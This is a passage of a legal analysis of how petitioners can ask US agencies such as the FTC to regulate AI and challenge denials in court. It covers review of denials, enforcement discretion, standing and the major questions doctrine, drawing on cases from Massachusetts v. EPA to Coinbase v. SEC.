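The challenge to the repeal has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of the finding, reports that the first petition for review reached the D.C. Circuit on February 18. A coalition including Massachusetts and California followed on March 19. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for briefs on the legality of the repeal. One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal during the case. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) reports that on July 29 most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. They argued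 that, after the comment period, EPA had replaced its futility analysis with one based on methods and data that nobody outside the agency had seen.

The main briefs still had no schedule in mid-August, according to another post critical of the finding, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The case was still pending on November 19, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026). A ruling before 2027 looks very unlikely.

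Because EPA based the repeal on the meaning of the Act, the ruling could bind later administrations. If the courts accept EPA's reading as the best one, a later president could not restore the vehicle standards unless Congress acted. If they reject it, a later EPA could not rely on that reading again.

A petitioner who asks an agency to regulate AI, and sues when the agency says it lacks the power, takes a similar risk. Until a court rules, the denial is only one administration's view of the statute, and the next administration can change it. If the petitioner loses, the ruling sets a precedent that the statute does not cover AI. The risk is worth taking when the legal argument is strong, such as the argument that the FTC has power over deceptive safety claims, but probably not when it is weak, such as the argument that a data center is a navigational aid.

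### Coinbase and a technology that did not fit the rules

Coinbase, a trading platform for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets, petitioned the SEC in July 2022 for new rules on when these assets count as securities. It argued that companies could not comply with the existing rules. Many blockchain networks have no central operator who could register an asset or make the required disclosures. Brokers must keep physical possession or control of their customers' securities, but the SEC's staff generally did not accept that holding an asset's cryptographic keys met this requirement. Coinbase also complained that a capital rule for brokers might force a parent company to put up an extra dollar for every dollar of digital assets its broker held for customers.

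After nine months without an answer, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit for mandamus. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating an unregistered exchange, and later that month the court told the SEC to report on the petition by October. The SEC denied the petition in December.

The SEC gave its reasons in one paragraph. It disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable. It said that it had discretion over its agenda, that it might learn more from work already under way, and that new rules would limit its choice among competing priorities.

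On January 13, 2025, the Third Circuit found the SEC's denial of Coinbase's petition arbitrary and capricious because the agency had barely explained it, and required a fuller explanation. The court's main criticism, quoted in ABC News' *Court tells SEC to lay out why it has declined Coinbase's request*, was that a single sentence of disagreement "does not provide us with any assurance" that the SEC had considered Coinbase's objections.

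The court refused to order the SEC to start a rulemaking. Courts have done so only in "the rarest and most compelling of circumstances", according to a passage quoted in Winston & Strawn's *US Appeals Court Orders the SEC to Revisit Digital Asset Rulemaking*. Coinbase had argued that the SEC changed its policy when it began suing crypto companies and therefore had to write rules. Judge Ambro replied that an agency may develop the law through individual cases. If the SEC sues a company, the company can argue in that case that the SEC has misread the law or failed to give fair notice of it.

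This part of the ruling hurts AI petitioners, because the FEC and the FTC both say they prefer to handle AI case by case, and under *Coinbase* they are generally free to do so. A crypto company can at least challenge the SEC's reading of the law if the SEC sues it, but a member of the public worried about frontier models has no such opportunity, because the FTC will never sue that person.

The court also gave little weight to individual officials' statements. In May 2021 the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, told Congress that only Congress could really address investor protection on crypto exchanges, but in December 2022 he told a reporter that the SEC had enough authority. Ambro held that individual commissioners and staff do not speak for the agency. By the same logic, a court would not treat Mufarrige's remark that there is "no appetite" for AI rules as the FTC's official answer to a petition.

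Judge Bibas wrote separately that the "old regulations fit poorly with this new technology", but he agreed with the result, and Coinbase did not get an order for new rules.

The SEC soon changed its attitude to crypto, but it did so because the administration had changed. Under new leadership, the agency dropped its enforcement suit against Coinbase in February 2025.

### What Thrivent adds

The D.C. Circuit found the SEC's three-paragraph letter to Thrivent inadequate in July 2026 for much the same reason. It held that an agency that cites limited resources must at least explain its choice in terms such as "identified priorities, urgency, or relative resource intensiveness". The SEC admitted that its letter did not address whether the arbitration rules broke federal law, which was the whole point of the petition. Its lawyers could not supply the missing reasons in court, because judges may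 uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made it.

Thrivent argued that an agency must grant any petition that shows an existing rule to be unlawful. The court rejected this argument, partly because every petitioner could then "jump to the front of the line" by alleging that a rule was illegal.

*Geller v. FCC* (1979), which Thrivent cited, could help AI petitioners. The FCC had proposed cable television rules and found them to be in the public interest, but put them off until Congress revised copyright law. Congress did so, and the FCC still refused to reconsider them. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had to decide whether its existing rules still served the public interest, but let the agency choose the procedure. If an agency shelves an AI rule to wait for a specific event, such as a vote on a bill or the end of a study, the petitioner should get a written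 promise to take the rule up afterward. The agency would then find it harder to refuse without a new reason.

The SEC moved toward Thrivent's view of the law while the case was pending. In September 2025 it announced that a clause requiring investors to arbitrate disputes with a company would not affect how it treats the company's registration documents, because securities law does not override the policy of the Federal Arbitration Act. The court cited this as a reason to expect the SEC to reconsider in good faith, and noted that the SEC could also help Thrivent without a new rule, for example by granting a waiver. A court is even less likely to order a rulemaking when the agency has such alternatives, and many agencies asked to regulate AI would have some, such as guidance, studies and individual cases.

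### Explanations that survive

*WildEarth Guardians v. EPA* (2014), the coal mine case that the D.C. Circuit contrasted with Thrivent's, is the best model for an agency that wants its denial to stand. EPA had to explain its limits and priorities in detail, which the judges would not second-guess, but it did not have to show that coal mines were harmless.

Two other cases in the *Thrivent* opinion show how little an agency can need to defend a denial. In 2020 the Department of Transportation won by pointing to a separate rulemaking that already covered many of the petitioner's concerns. In 2001 the Drug Enforcement Administration won even though its denial letter gave no reasoning, because it produced another document from the same time that explained the decision. A petitioner who receives a short letter should therefore ask for any accompanying memorandum before suing.

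An agency has more to explain in court if it says that its current rules are safe. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), the FCC had closed its own inquiry into whether to revise its 1996 limits on human exposure to radio waves from phones and other wireless devices, concluding that the limits were adequate. The D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's explanation about cancer but not its treatment of evidence that exposure below the limits might cause other harms. The FCC had relied largely on brief assurances from the FDA, and neither agency had explained why it found the contrary evidence unconvincing. The court took no side on the science. It ordered the FCC to provide a reasoned explanation and left the 1996 limits in force.

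EPA won in *WildEarth* by citing its own workload, which it knew better than anyone. The FCC lost because it made a factual claim about health and did not address the evidence against it. An agency that denies an AI petition would be wise not to claim that frontier models are safe, since the petitioner can respond with test results and incidents. If the agency does make that claim, the petitioner should focus the challenge on it.

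### How long it takes, and what the winner gets

The table shows how many years after the petition each step came.

| Case | Petition | Denial | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* | October 1999 | 3.9 years | 7.5 years | Denial vacated; endangerment finding after 10.1 years, first standards in 2010 |
| *WildEarth Guardians v. EPA* | June 2010 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | Denial upheld, no rule |
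| *Thrivent v. SEC* | December 2021 | 3.3 years | 4.6 years | New explanation required, no order to make a rule |
| *Coinbase v. SEC* | July 2022 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | New explanation required, no order to make a rule |

Even the fastest of these cases took two and a half years. Three of the four petitioners won, but no court ordered the agency to issue a rule. A winning petitioner usually gets a better explanation from the agency, which may still deny the petition. In *Thrivent*, the court set no deadline for the new decision, so if the SEC delays again, Thrivent would have to file another suit over unreasonable delay.

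The greenhouse gas petitioners got much more, but only because the Act required regulation once EPA found a danger, the scientific evidence was strong, and a president who wanted to regulate took office less than two years after the ruling. Without that president, EPA might have spent years more on its reasons. The repeal in 2026 shows that even this win depended on who was president.

A better explanation can still be useful because it commits the agency to specific reasons, which a later petition can attack when the facts change. If an agency says in 2027 that AI models are not yet capable of some kind of attack, it will need another reason once a model carries one out. A company that needs a waiver or a clear answer may find this worth the cost of a lawsuit. But a lawsuit of this kind is unlikely to help someone who wants a rule in place before the next generation of models.

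### The attempt to get stricter review

In the veterans' case *McKinney v. Collins*, the petitioner asked the Supreme Court to make these denials easier to challenge by overruling the part of *Massachusetts v. EPA* that describes their review as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". In the question presented, reproduced in Fed Circuit Blog's *McKinney v. Collins*, McKinney called the right to petition "illusory" and said that agencies can deliberately let a petition sit for years and then deny it for reasons that do not address its main point.

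The Court declined to hear the case on June 1, 2026, without giving reasons. The deferential test stands for now, but another petitioner could try again because a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits.

McKinney's complaint seems partly right. Seven weeks later, *Thrivent* showed that courts will reject an empty denial, so the right to petition is not quite illusory. But Thrivent had waited more than three years for the denial. Stricter review would have drawbacks too. Agencies would have less time to write rules if they had to defend every denial in detail, and companies that want weaker rules could use the stricter test as easily as safety groups could. Thrivent and Coinbase, which won the two recent cases, were both businesses asking for rules that suited them better.

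The Supreme Court may have to revisit *Massachusetts* anyway if the endangerment case reaches it. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, and Chief Justice Roberts dissented.

### An AI petition denied for lack of power

Suppose someone petitions the FTC for a rule on AI safety claims. The rule would require any developer that tells customers its frontier model will not help anyone make a biological weapon to keep the test results behind that claim and show them to the FTC on request. The FTC denies the petition, saying that section 5 of the FTC Act protects people as buyers, that bioweapons are a matter of national security, and that Congress is still considering how to regulate AI.

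A court would interpret section 5 independently. A developer that misleads customers about a product's safety commits a fairly ordinary form of deception, whatever kind of disaster the claim concerns. The pending bills would not help the FTC much, since the Supreme Court gave little weight to that kind of evidence in 2007. The president's 2025 order would require FTC staff, but not judges, to follow the FTC's narrow reading if the Attorney General had adopted it.

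The petitioner would probably win on this request. A petition asking the FTC to require testing of every frontier model before release would be much harder to defend. The FTC would have to rely on its power over unfair practices, and a court might doubt that an attack by a stranger who used the model counts as an injury to consumers.

Even if the petitioner won on the narrow request, the court would only vacate the denial or send it back to the FTC, and say that the agency had misread its statute. Congress allows but does not require the FTC to write rules of this kind, so the FTC could accept the ruling and deny the petition again for a different reason, as the Federal Power Commission was free to do in 1975.

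### The same denial, rewritten on resources

The FTC's lawyers might avoid that first loss by starting with the reasons they would give in a second denial. A careless denial would say that the agency has limited staff, has other priorities and does not plan any AI rules. After *Thrivent* and *Coinbase*, that denial should fail in court, because the FTC could send it to any petitioner.

In a careful denial, the FTC would state how many lawyers its consumer protection bureau has and which rules they are working on. It would explain that it has put children's privacy first because children are being harmed now, and that its study of companion chatbots may show how companies test for harm. It would also promise to sue developers that make false safety claims, and argue that a few cases would deter the others at less cost than a rule. A court would probably uphold this denial, because the FTC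 would be following EPA's method in *WildEarth* and is allowed under *Coinbase* to choose cases over rules.

The petitioner could still argue that the denial ignores a plausible danger to life, which an agency must reasonably address. The FTC could meet this requirement with a page or two on why record-keeping would do little to prevent an attack. The petitioner could also argue that the FTC overlooked specific evidence in the petition, such as internal tests that did not match a developer's published safety claims. Finally, the petitioner could look for a legal mistake in the FTC's policy reasons. If the FTC calls bioweapons a low priority because they are "outside our consumer mission", a court could treat that as a claim about the statute and review it as a question of law.

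The hardest denial to beat would combine both grounds, with a paragraph on lack of power followed by several pages on limited resources. A court could follow Judge Randolph's 2005 approach by assuming that the FTC has the power and upholding the denial on the resource grounds. The petitioner would then spend years in court without learning whether the statute covers AI. Filing a separate request for an interpretation alongside the petition makes this outcome less likely.

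A petitioner who expects to be denied is better off if the FTC cites only limited resources than if it says it lacks authority. A denial based on resources leaves the FTC's power intact, so a later FTC with more money or different priorities could grant the same petition without reversing an earlier reading of its statute.

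## Cases that end before the merits: enforcement discretion and standing

Many lawsuits over an agency's refusal to act end before a judge decides whether the agency was right. If the challenger wanted the agency to pursue a particular company, the court will usually hold that it cannot review the refusal. If the challenger cannot show an injury of its own, the court has no power to hear the case. Thrivent and Coinbase avoided both problems because they had asked for rules and were themselves subject to SEC rules. A hospital or safety group asking for oversight of someone else's AI model would find both much harder to avoid.

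### When an agency declines to enforce

The challengers in the Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) were prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas. They complained to the FDA that it had never approved the drugs for executions, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. They wanted the FDA to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied them. The FDA's commissioner refused, saying that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and that he would not use it anyway because he saw no serious danger to public health.

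The D.C. Circuit ruled for the prisoners, and the Supreme Court reversed. The APA bars court review of decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", and Justice Rehnquist held that courts should presume this covers any refusal to enforce. An agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff should work on something else instead. An agency that does nothing also does not coerce anyone, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect.

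Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when to act. Under a statute on union elections, for example, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause, so a court can check whether the Secretary complied. The FDA's statute only authorized it to investigate. The FTC Act lets the FTC judge whether a case would serve the public interest, so a court would probably treat an FTC refusal to act like the FDA's.

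The Court noted that the prisoners had not asked for a rule, so the case did not concern refusals to make one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* it confirmed that courts can review such refusals, though with great deference. A group therefore probably cannot sue the FTC for refusing to stop one developer from releasing a model, but it can sue if the FTC refuses its request for a rule that covers every developer.

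### The exceptions in the fourth footnote

The Court's fourth footnote left open whether judges could review two kinds of refusal. In one, an agency refuses to act "based solely on the belief that it lacks jurisdiction". In the other, it adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". The Court said only that the statute might allow review in such cases. Justice Brennan, who joined the opinion, thought other refusals also remained open to challenge, such as one that violates the Constitution or one made in return for a bribe.

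Agencies can easily avoid the exception for mistaken beliefs about jurisdiction, even though it seems to suit AI cases, because it covers only refusals based "solely" on such a belief. In *Chaney*, the FDA commissioner questioned the agency's jurisdiction but also relied on discretion, so the Court ruled for the FDA without deciding whether it had the power. Any agency's lawyers can add a similar sentence about discretion. An agency that ignores the request is even harder to challenge under the exception. Justice Marshall, who thought courts should review these refusals deferentially, pointed out that the exception seems to assume the agency has given reasons.

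As an example of abdication, the Court cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against a federal department that kept funding segregated schools. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* says only that a policy of abdication "might possibly" rebut the presumption against review. For a court to find abdication, an agency would probably have to announce that it will never apply its statute to AI developers. The FTC has announced nothing like that and promises to bring cases.

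### The fish that glowed

The closest precedent for AI is a case about an aquarium fish. Yorktown Technologies inserted sea coral genes into zebra fish, which made them glow bright red under certain light. The FDA has power over new animal drugs, which can include DNA inserted into an animal. In fall 2003, Yorktown's chief executive allegedly asked an FDA official what the agency thought of the fish. FDA staff looked at material on the company's website and consulted the Department of Agriculture.

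On December 9, 2003, the FDA announced that tropical aquarium fish are not food and that it had no evidence Yorktown's fish threatened the environment more than ordinary zebra fish. The agency said that "in the absence of a clear risk to the public health," it "finds no reason to regulate these particular fish." The next day, Yorktown announced that a limited number were on sale.

The International Center for Technology Assessment, which also led the nanotechnology petitions, sued with other groups. They argued that the FDA had wrongly believed it lacked jurisdiction, which would have brought the case within the fourth footnote. Judge Ricardo Urbina of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit in March 2005 and declined to change his ruling a year later, in *International Center for Technology Assessment v. Thompson* (2006). Citing a 2001 D.C. Circuit decision,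 he accepted that a mistaken belief about jurisdiction can overcome the presumption. But the FDA had written that it found no reason to regulate the fish, and had never said that it lacked the power to.

The groups also argued that the FDA should have studied the environmental effects before letting the fish go on sale. Urbina ruled that the FDA had only declined to act, not authorized the sale, and that the environmental statutes apply to agency actions. He also refused to treat Yorktown's informal contacts with the FDA as an application for approval, which would have obliged the agency to apply the statute's safety standards. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the plaintiffs' last motion in January 2007 (*International Center for Technology Assessment v. Leavitt*, 2007).

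An AI developer could follow the same path by informally describing a new model to officials, receiving a short statement that they see no reason to intervene, and releasing the model the next day. Nobody could challenge the statement as an approval, because legally it would not be one. The agency would keep its power for cases it cared about more, just as the FDA later used its power to approve chickens engineered to lay eggs containing a medicine.

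The center had much more success when it petitioned for rules. It was among the greenhouse gas petitioners who won in 2007, and it eventually got answers on nanotechnology. Had it petitioned the FDA for a rule on genetically engineered pets, the agency would have had to give a reply that a court could review. The center could still have lost, since the FDA had a plausible reason for not regulating the fish.

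### The 2023 complaint about OpenAI

On March 30, 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, filed a 46-page complaint with the FTC that called OpenAI's GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and block further commercial releases until safeguards were in place. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own published warnings about the model. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reports that European consumer advocates called for action at the same time.

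According to CAIDP's own chronology, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), one of its fellows told the commissioners at a public meeting on May 18 that the FTC had not even acknowledged the complaint. CAIDP filed new evidence on July 10, and newspapers reported soon afterward that the FTC had opened an investigation. In its demand letter, the FTC asked OpenAI about its policies for developing models, the complaints it had received, and how it filtered and audited their output. In November CAIDP filed another 37 pages urging the FTC to complete its investigation. The chronology records no order against OpenAI, and the company kept releasing models.

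So the complaint may have helped to start an investigation within four months, much faster than any petition for a rule described so far. CAIDP says the demand letter closely followed its complaint, though the FTC had its own reasons to look at the world's most popular chatbot. But CAIDP had no way to make the FTC finish, because after *Chaney* it could not have sued over a decision to close the case or leave it open indefinitely. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) argued in a second complaint that OpenAI had failed to show that its products met public policy standards for responsible AI, but it had no way to compel the FTC to act either.

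Ten days before its complaint, CAIDP had also promised to petition for a rule covering the whole generative AI industry. A group with enough staff should file a complaint and a petition as separate documents. The complaint may get quick attention if the agency is interested, and the petition preserves the group's right to sue if it isn't.

### Who may sue over a danger to everyone

Any interested person may petition an agency, but a petitioner who is refused cannot sue in federal court without standing. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". Justice Scalia summed it up as the question "What's it to you?" The petitioner must have a personal injury that is either present or likely soon.

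AI developers can nearly always show standing to challenge a rule that requires them to do something, because the requirement itself injures them. Standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who want an agency to regulate someone else, as the Supreme Court repeated in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* in June 2024. The plaintiffs there were doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion, who challenged FDA decisions in 2016 and 2021 that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. They did not prescribe the drug, but argued that more women would have complications and that doctors would have to spend time and money treating them.

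Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the plaintiffs had to show "a predictable chain of events" from the FDA's decision to their own injury, and had not done so. He also rejected what he called "doctor standing" altogether. If a pediatrician could sue over a new school football league because it might mean more concussions to treat, doctors could challenge almost any policy that affects health. The associations' own spending on the issue did not give them standing either.

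Under the opinion, some plaintiffs can have standing even if the agency does not regulate them. When an agency regulates a business too loosely, the business's competitors, suppliers and customers may suffer financial losses that count as injuries for standing. A company that bought a defective AI system is therefore more likely to have standing than a group that studies AI risk.

### Multiplying a small risk by a large membership

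Advocacy groups can sue on behalf of their members if at least one member has standing. Some have argued that a small risk to each member makes it nearly certain that someone in the group will be harmed. This argument worked in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. EPA had allowed farmers to keep using some of it despite an international ban. A thinner ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer.

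The judges had at first dismissed the suit because the yearly risk was trivial. By their calculation, about 12,000 years would pass before the rule killed one of the group's members. EPA's own expert then told them that a lifetime figure made more sense. Over a lifetime, the rule gave each person a chance of nonfatal skin cancer of 1 in 200,000 according to the industry, or 1 in 129,000 according to EPA. The group had nearly half a million members:

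- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 expected cancers;
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9 expected cancers.

The court inferred that two to four of the group's members would get cancer because of the rule, and found that enough for standing. If the members' risks are independent, the chance that at least one gets cancer is about 92 percent using the industry's risk figure and 98 percent using EPA's. The court declined to say whether this kind of arithmetic is the right approach in general, and the group lost on the merits.

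A year later, Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, was much less receptive in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Public Citizen wanted a stricter rule on dashboard warnings for underinflated tires and said that the existing one would lead to several hundred avoidable injuries a year. Kavanaugh objected that nobody could say who would be hurt or when, and that adding together 130,000 remote claims did not make any of them less remote. Because of earlier decisions, he still allowed standing where an agency's action substantially increases a person's risk and the resulting total risk is also substantial, but he read "substantial" very strictly and asked Public Citizen for numbers.

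Public Citizen's statistician supplied them, and they were larger than the ozone figures. The table multiplies each risk by the group's membership.

| Case and source of the figure | Added lifetime risk per person | Members | Expected harm to members | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, industry | 1 in 200,000, skin cancer | about 500,000 | 2.5 cancers | Yes |
| Ozone, EPA | 1 in 129,000, skin cancer | about 500,000 | 3.9 cancers | Yes |
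| Tires, Public Citizen's low estimate | 1.2 in 100,000, death | 130,000 | 1.6 deaths | No |
| Tires, Public Citizen's high estimate | 8.3 in 100,000, death | 130,000 | 10.8 deaths | No |

Public Citizen lost *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (D.C. Cir. 2008) because the judges did not trust its numbers. The judges found that its statistician had included recalled tires, which often fail for other reasons. He had also counted the 58 percent of cars that would warn drivers earlier under the group's preferred standard, but not the 39 percent that would warn them later. In the ozone case, both sides had used a model built by EPA's own expert, so there was much less to dispute.

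Public Citizen made another mistake in court. It had told the agency that it would accept either warning systems that worked with all replacement tires or a printed list of compatible tires, but it measured the danger only against the stricter option. The judges held that it also had to show that drivers were worse off than they would be with the list. A petitioner who asks for an AI safety standard but offers to settle for a written interpretation may likewise have to prove that the lack of that interpretation puts people in danger. It would be safer to file the fallback as a separate petition.

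The ozone decision is also weaker since *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a group cannot rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member will be hurt. A group suing over AI should name a member and explain why that person is in danger.

### The drone case

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) spent six years trying to get privacy rules for drones and never got a ruling on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could write them. EPIC petitioned the FAA in 2012, and the FAA dismissed the petition 33 months later. EPIC then had 60 days to go to court but took 125, according to Courthouse News' *Drone Privacy Advocates Lose Round in D.C. Circuit*. The D.C. Circuit found no reasonable grounds for the delay and dismissed the case, as summarized in Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2016).

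EPIC had another chance when the FAA issued its rule on small commercial drones in June 2016. The FAA said that privacy was outside the rule's scope, and that reading its statute to cover privacy would be "a significant expansion" of its authority as a safety agency. EPIC argued that Congress had told the FAA to address the hazards of drones and that spying is one of them. An AI petitioner would want a judge to settle this kind of dispute over the limits of an agency's authority.

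In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the D.C. Circuit dismissed EPIC's challenge to a drone rule without reaching the merits because EPIC had not shown an injury. Two members of its advisory board had sworn that they worried about drones watching them. Much of their evidence concerned delivery drones, which the rule mostly did not authorize. On the remaining evidence, the court would have had to assume that the rule would bring more drones to their areas, that the drones would carry cameras, that someone would keep the recordings, and that the recordings would invade the two members' privacy. The court called this too speculative.

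EPIC could also have claimed an injury to itself as an organization. The court had reminded it to file sworn evidence of one, but it filed none and instead pointed to the "About" page of its website. The judges contrasted this with a 2015 case in which People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals had standing to sue the Department of Agriculture for failing to regulate the treatment of birds. That group had sworn statements showing that it used the department's inspection reports and filed complaints with the department, but could do neither for birds.

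An AI safety group could try the same argument if it relies on government reports about AI models. Its case would be stronger if it asked for a rule requiring the agency to publish at least a summary of what developers report, because it cannot easily claim to be harmed by the lack of reports it would never have seen. After the 2024 mifepristone decision, it should not rely on the money it spends gathering the missing information as its basis for standing.

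### A hospital after an AI-assisted attack

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records for a week. The hospital petitions an agency for a rule requiring developers to test models for hacking ability and fix what they find before release. The agency replies that it has no power to issue such a rule, and the hospital sues.

A hospital that had only treated the victims of an attack elsewhere would lack standing, for the same reason as the doctors in the mifepristone case. A hospital that was itself attacked, and lost money and the use of its computers, plainly has a concrete injury. But a new rule cannot undo the attack, so the hospital must also show that another one is likely. The doctors had no evidence that anyone had sued them or raised their insurance costs, whereas the hospital could produce a higher premium, a record of repeated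 attempts, and a technical report identifying the AI model.

Causation is harder to show because any attack that follows the agency's refusal depends on the choices of criminals, which courts are reluctant to predict. The agency would also argue that criminals could switch to a foreign model that the rule would not cover. The hospital's best reply is that a rule need only reduce the risk, which was enough in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The hospital would need an expert to show that the model made the attack possible, or at least much cheaper, and that available substitutes were worse.

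A reporting duty is easier for an agency to adopt than a testing standard, but it makes standing harder for the hospital to prove. Reports protect the hospital only if officials read them, find a danger and persuade the developer to act, and a judge could call any of those steps speculative.

A company in Hugging Face's position would have a simpler case, because OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without any criminal choosing the target. The company would still have to show that something similar could happen again.

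### A state

Massachusetts had standing in 2007 partly because it was a state. The Supreme Court gave it "special solicitude", noting that states had given up some of their power to regulate when they joined the Union. Massachusetts also had an injury of its own, because rising seas were eroding coastal land it owned. The lower court's judges had disagreed about whether the harm was particular to the state. By the Supreme Court's account, Judge Sentelle saw only a harm to "humanity at large", but Judge Tatel's dissent recognized the state's loss of coast.

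In an AI case, a state could point to harm to its own computers, as Massachusetts did to its coast. If an AI-assisted attack had hit its benefits system or public hospitals, the state could make all of the private hospital's arguments and also ask for special solicitude. But the Supreme Court also relied on the Clean Air Act, which ordered EPA to protect Massachusetts, among others, and gave the state a specific right to challenge a rejected petition. No statute gives states a similar protection or right for AI.

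Courts have since become less willing to grant states standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that the federal government was arresting too few of the immigrants a statute said it "shall" arrest, and that this cost them money. The Supreme Court held that the states had no standing, because courts do not traditionally hear complaints that the government should arrest or prosecute somebody else. It left open whether the result would differ if the government abandoned enforcement entirely. Justice Gorsuch suggested that lower courts stop using special solicitude. *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility"?* (Myers and Smith, 2024) asks which of the two states now receive in environmental cases.

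A state should therefore ask for a rule, as a private petitioner should. If it sues because the FTC has not prosecuted an AI developer, it faces both *Chaney* and *Texas*. Even when it seeks a rule, it should rely mainly on damage to its own property and treat special solicitude as extra support. It is still probably the best of the three plaintiffs, because it has the most systems that could be attacked and the money to prove what happened.

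### A group worried about extinction

A group whose members fear that AI will kill everyone would have the weakest case for standing, despite the seriousness of the harm, because it would struggle to show that the danger is close enough and that the agency's refusal makes it substantially worse. The number of victims would not be an obstacle, since Kavanaugh accepted in the tire case that a death is a personal injury however many other people die, just as each victim of a mass poisoning has a separate claim.

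Suppose, for illustration, that an expert estimates a 5 percent chance of extinction during the members' lifetimes and thinks the requested rule would remove one hundredth of that risk. The rule would then cut each member's risk by 1 in 2,000. That is about 65 times the increase that EPA's figures showed in the ozone case, so the reduction would easily be large enough for standing if a judge believed the estimates.

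A judge probably would not accept an estimate of extinction risk from AI as proof of standing. In the tire case, the statistician had records of real accidents, and the plaintiff still lost because of which tires he had counted. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, and experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously. The plaintiff has to prove standing, so the agency would not have to prove that the risk is low.

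A large membership also helps much less than it did with skin cancer. Members develop cancer independently, so in a large enough group at least one almost certainly will. Extinction would kill every member at once, so if its chance is 5 percent, the chance that at least one member dies from it is also 5 percent, whether the group has ten members or half a million.

The group would do better to sue over a smaller, nearer danger that the same rule would reduce. It could recruit a hospital or software company that has already suffered a cyberattack, name it in the lawsuit, and file sworn evidence of the damage with its opening brief. The claim has to fit the group's purpose, so a group that wants to sue over hacking should say in its founding documents that it works on dangerous AI in general, not only on extinction risk.

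## The major questions doctrine and what it would do to an AI rule

If an agency adopts an AI rule, the developers it covers can sue at once, and they will have little trouble showing standing. They will probably argue that Congress would not have used general language to give the agency such an important decision. Tobacco companies won with that argument in 2000, partly because the FDA had spent decades saying it had no power over cigarettes.

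### How the FDA's refusals came back in court

In May 1977, the antismoking group Action on Smoking and Health and thirteen allies asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes that contain nicotine and to let only pharmacies sell them. They relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines a drug to include any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body".

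The FDA refused in December. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Action on Smoking and Health v. Patricia Roberts Harris* (1980), Commissioner Donald Kennedy said that cigarettes counted as drugs only if sellers made health claims for them. He added that neither a serious danger to health nor the lack of another agency with authority could give the FDA jurisdiction. An agency could give the same answer to a complaint that no agency has authority over AI.

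The group sued and lost. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the FDA, mainly because officials had told Congress for years how they read the statute, and Congress had not overridden them. The judges wrote that if the statute needed to be broader, "that is the job of Congress". A court would not defer like this after *Loper Bright*.

Other petitioners had won a similar case a few years earlier, but Congress overrode the ruling. In 1974 the Consumer Product Safety Commission denied a petition to regulate high-tar cigarettes as hazardous substances. A federal district court ruled in April 1975 that the Commission did have the power to do so. Two months later, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to remove that power, and the change became law in May 1976.

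In August 1996, the FDA reversed its position on cigarettes. It now had evidence from the manufacturers' statements and research that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine. Its rule banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising. The FDA estimated that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and found that 82 percent of adult smokers had first tried a cigarette before turning 18.

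The Supreme Court struck the rule down, 5-4, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), partly because of the FDA's own findings. The Act requires drugs and devices to be safe, and the FDA had described cigarettes as so dangerous that it would have had to ban them, which Congress clearly did not want. Over 35 years, Congress had also passed its own tobacco laws, on matters such as advertising and warning labels. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, the justices found that these laws left the FDA no role, and noted that the agency had often denied having one. Justice O'Connor added that common sense should guide judges on whether Congress would delegate a decision of "such economic and political magnitude".

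Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, 32 years after the petition. By 2023, the D.C. Circuit was hearing an ordinary dispute about how the agency had used that power, namely whether it had properly weighed the benefits of one company's products for adult smokers against the risks to young people.

An agency's refusal to act for lack of power therefore makes later regulation harder to defend, though the effect may not appear for decades. If the FTC formally told a petitioner in 2027 that section 5 does not cover AI safety, developers would quote the letter against any later FTC that reversed that position. This is another reason for a petitioner to prefer a denial based on limited resources.

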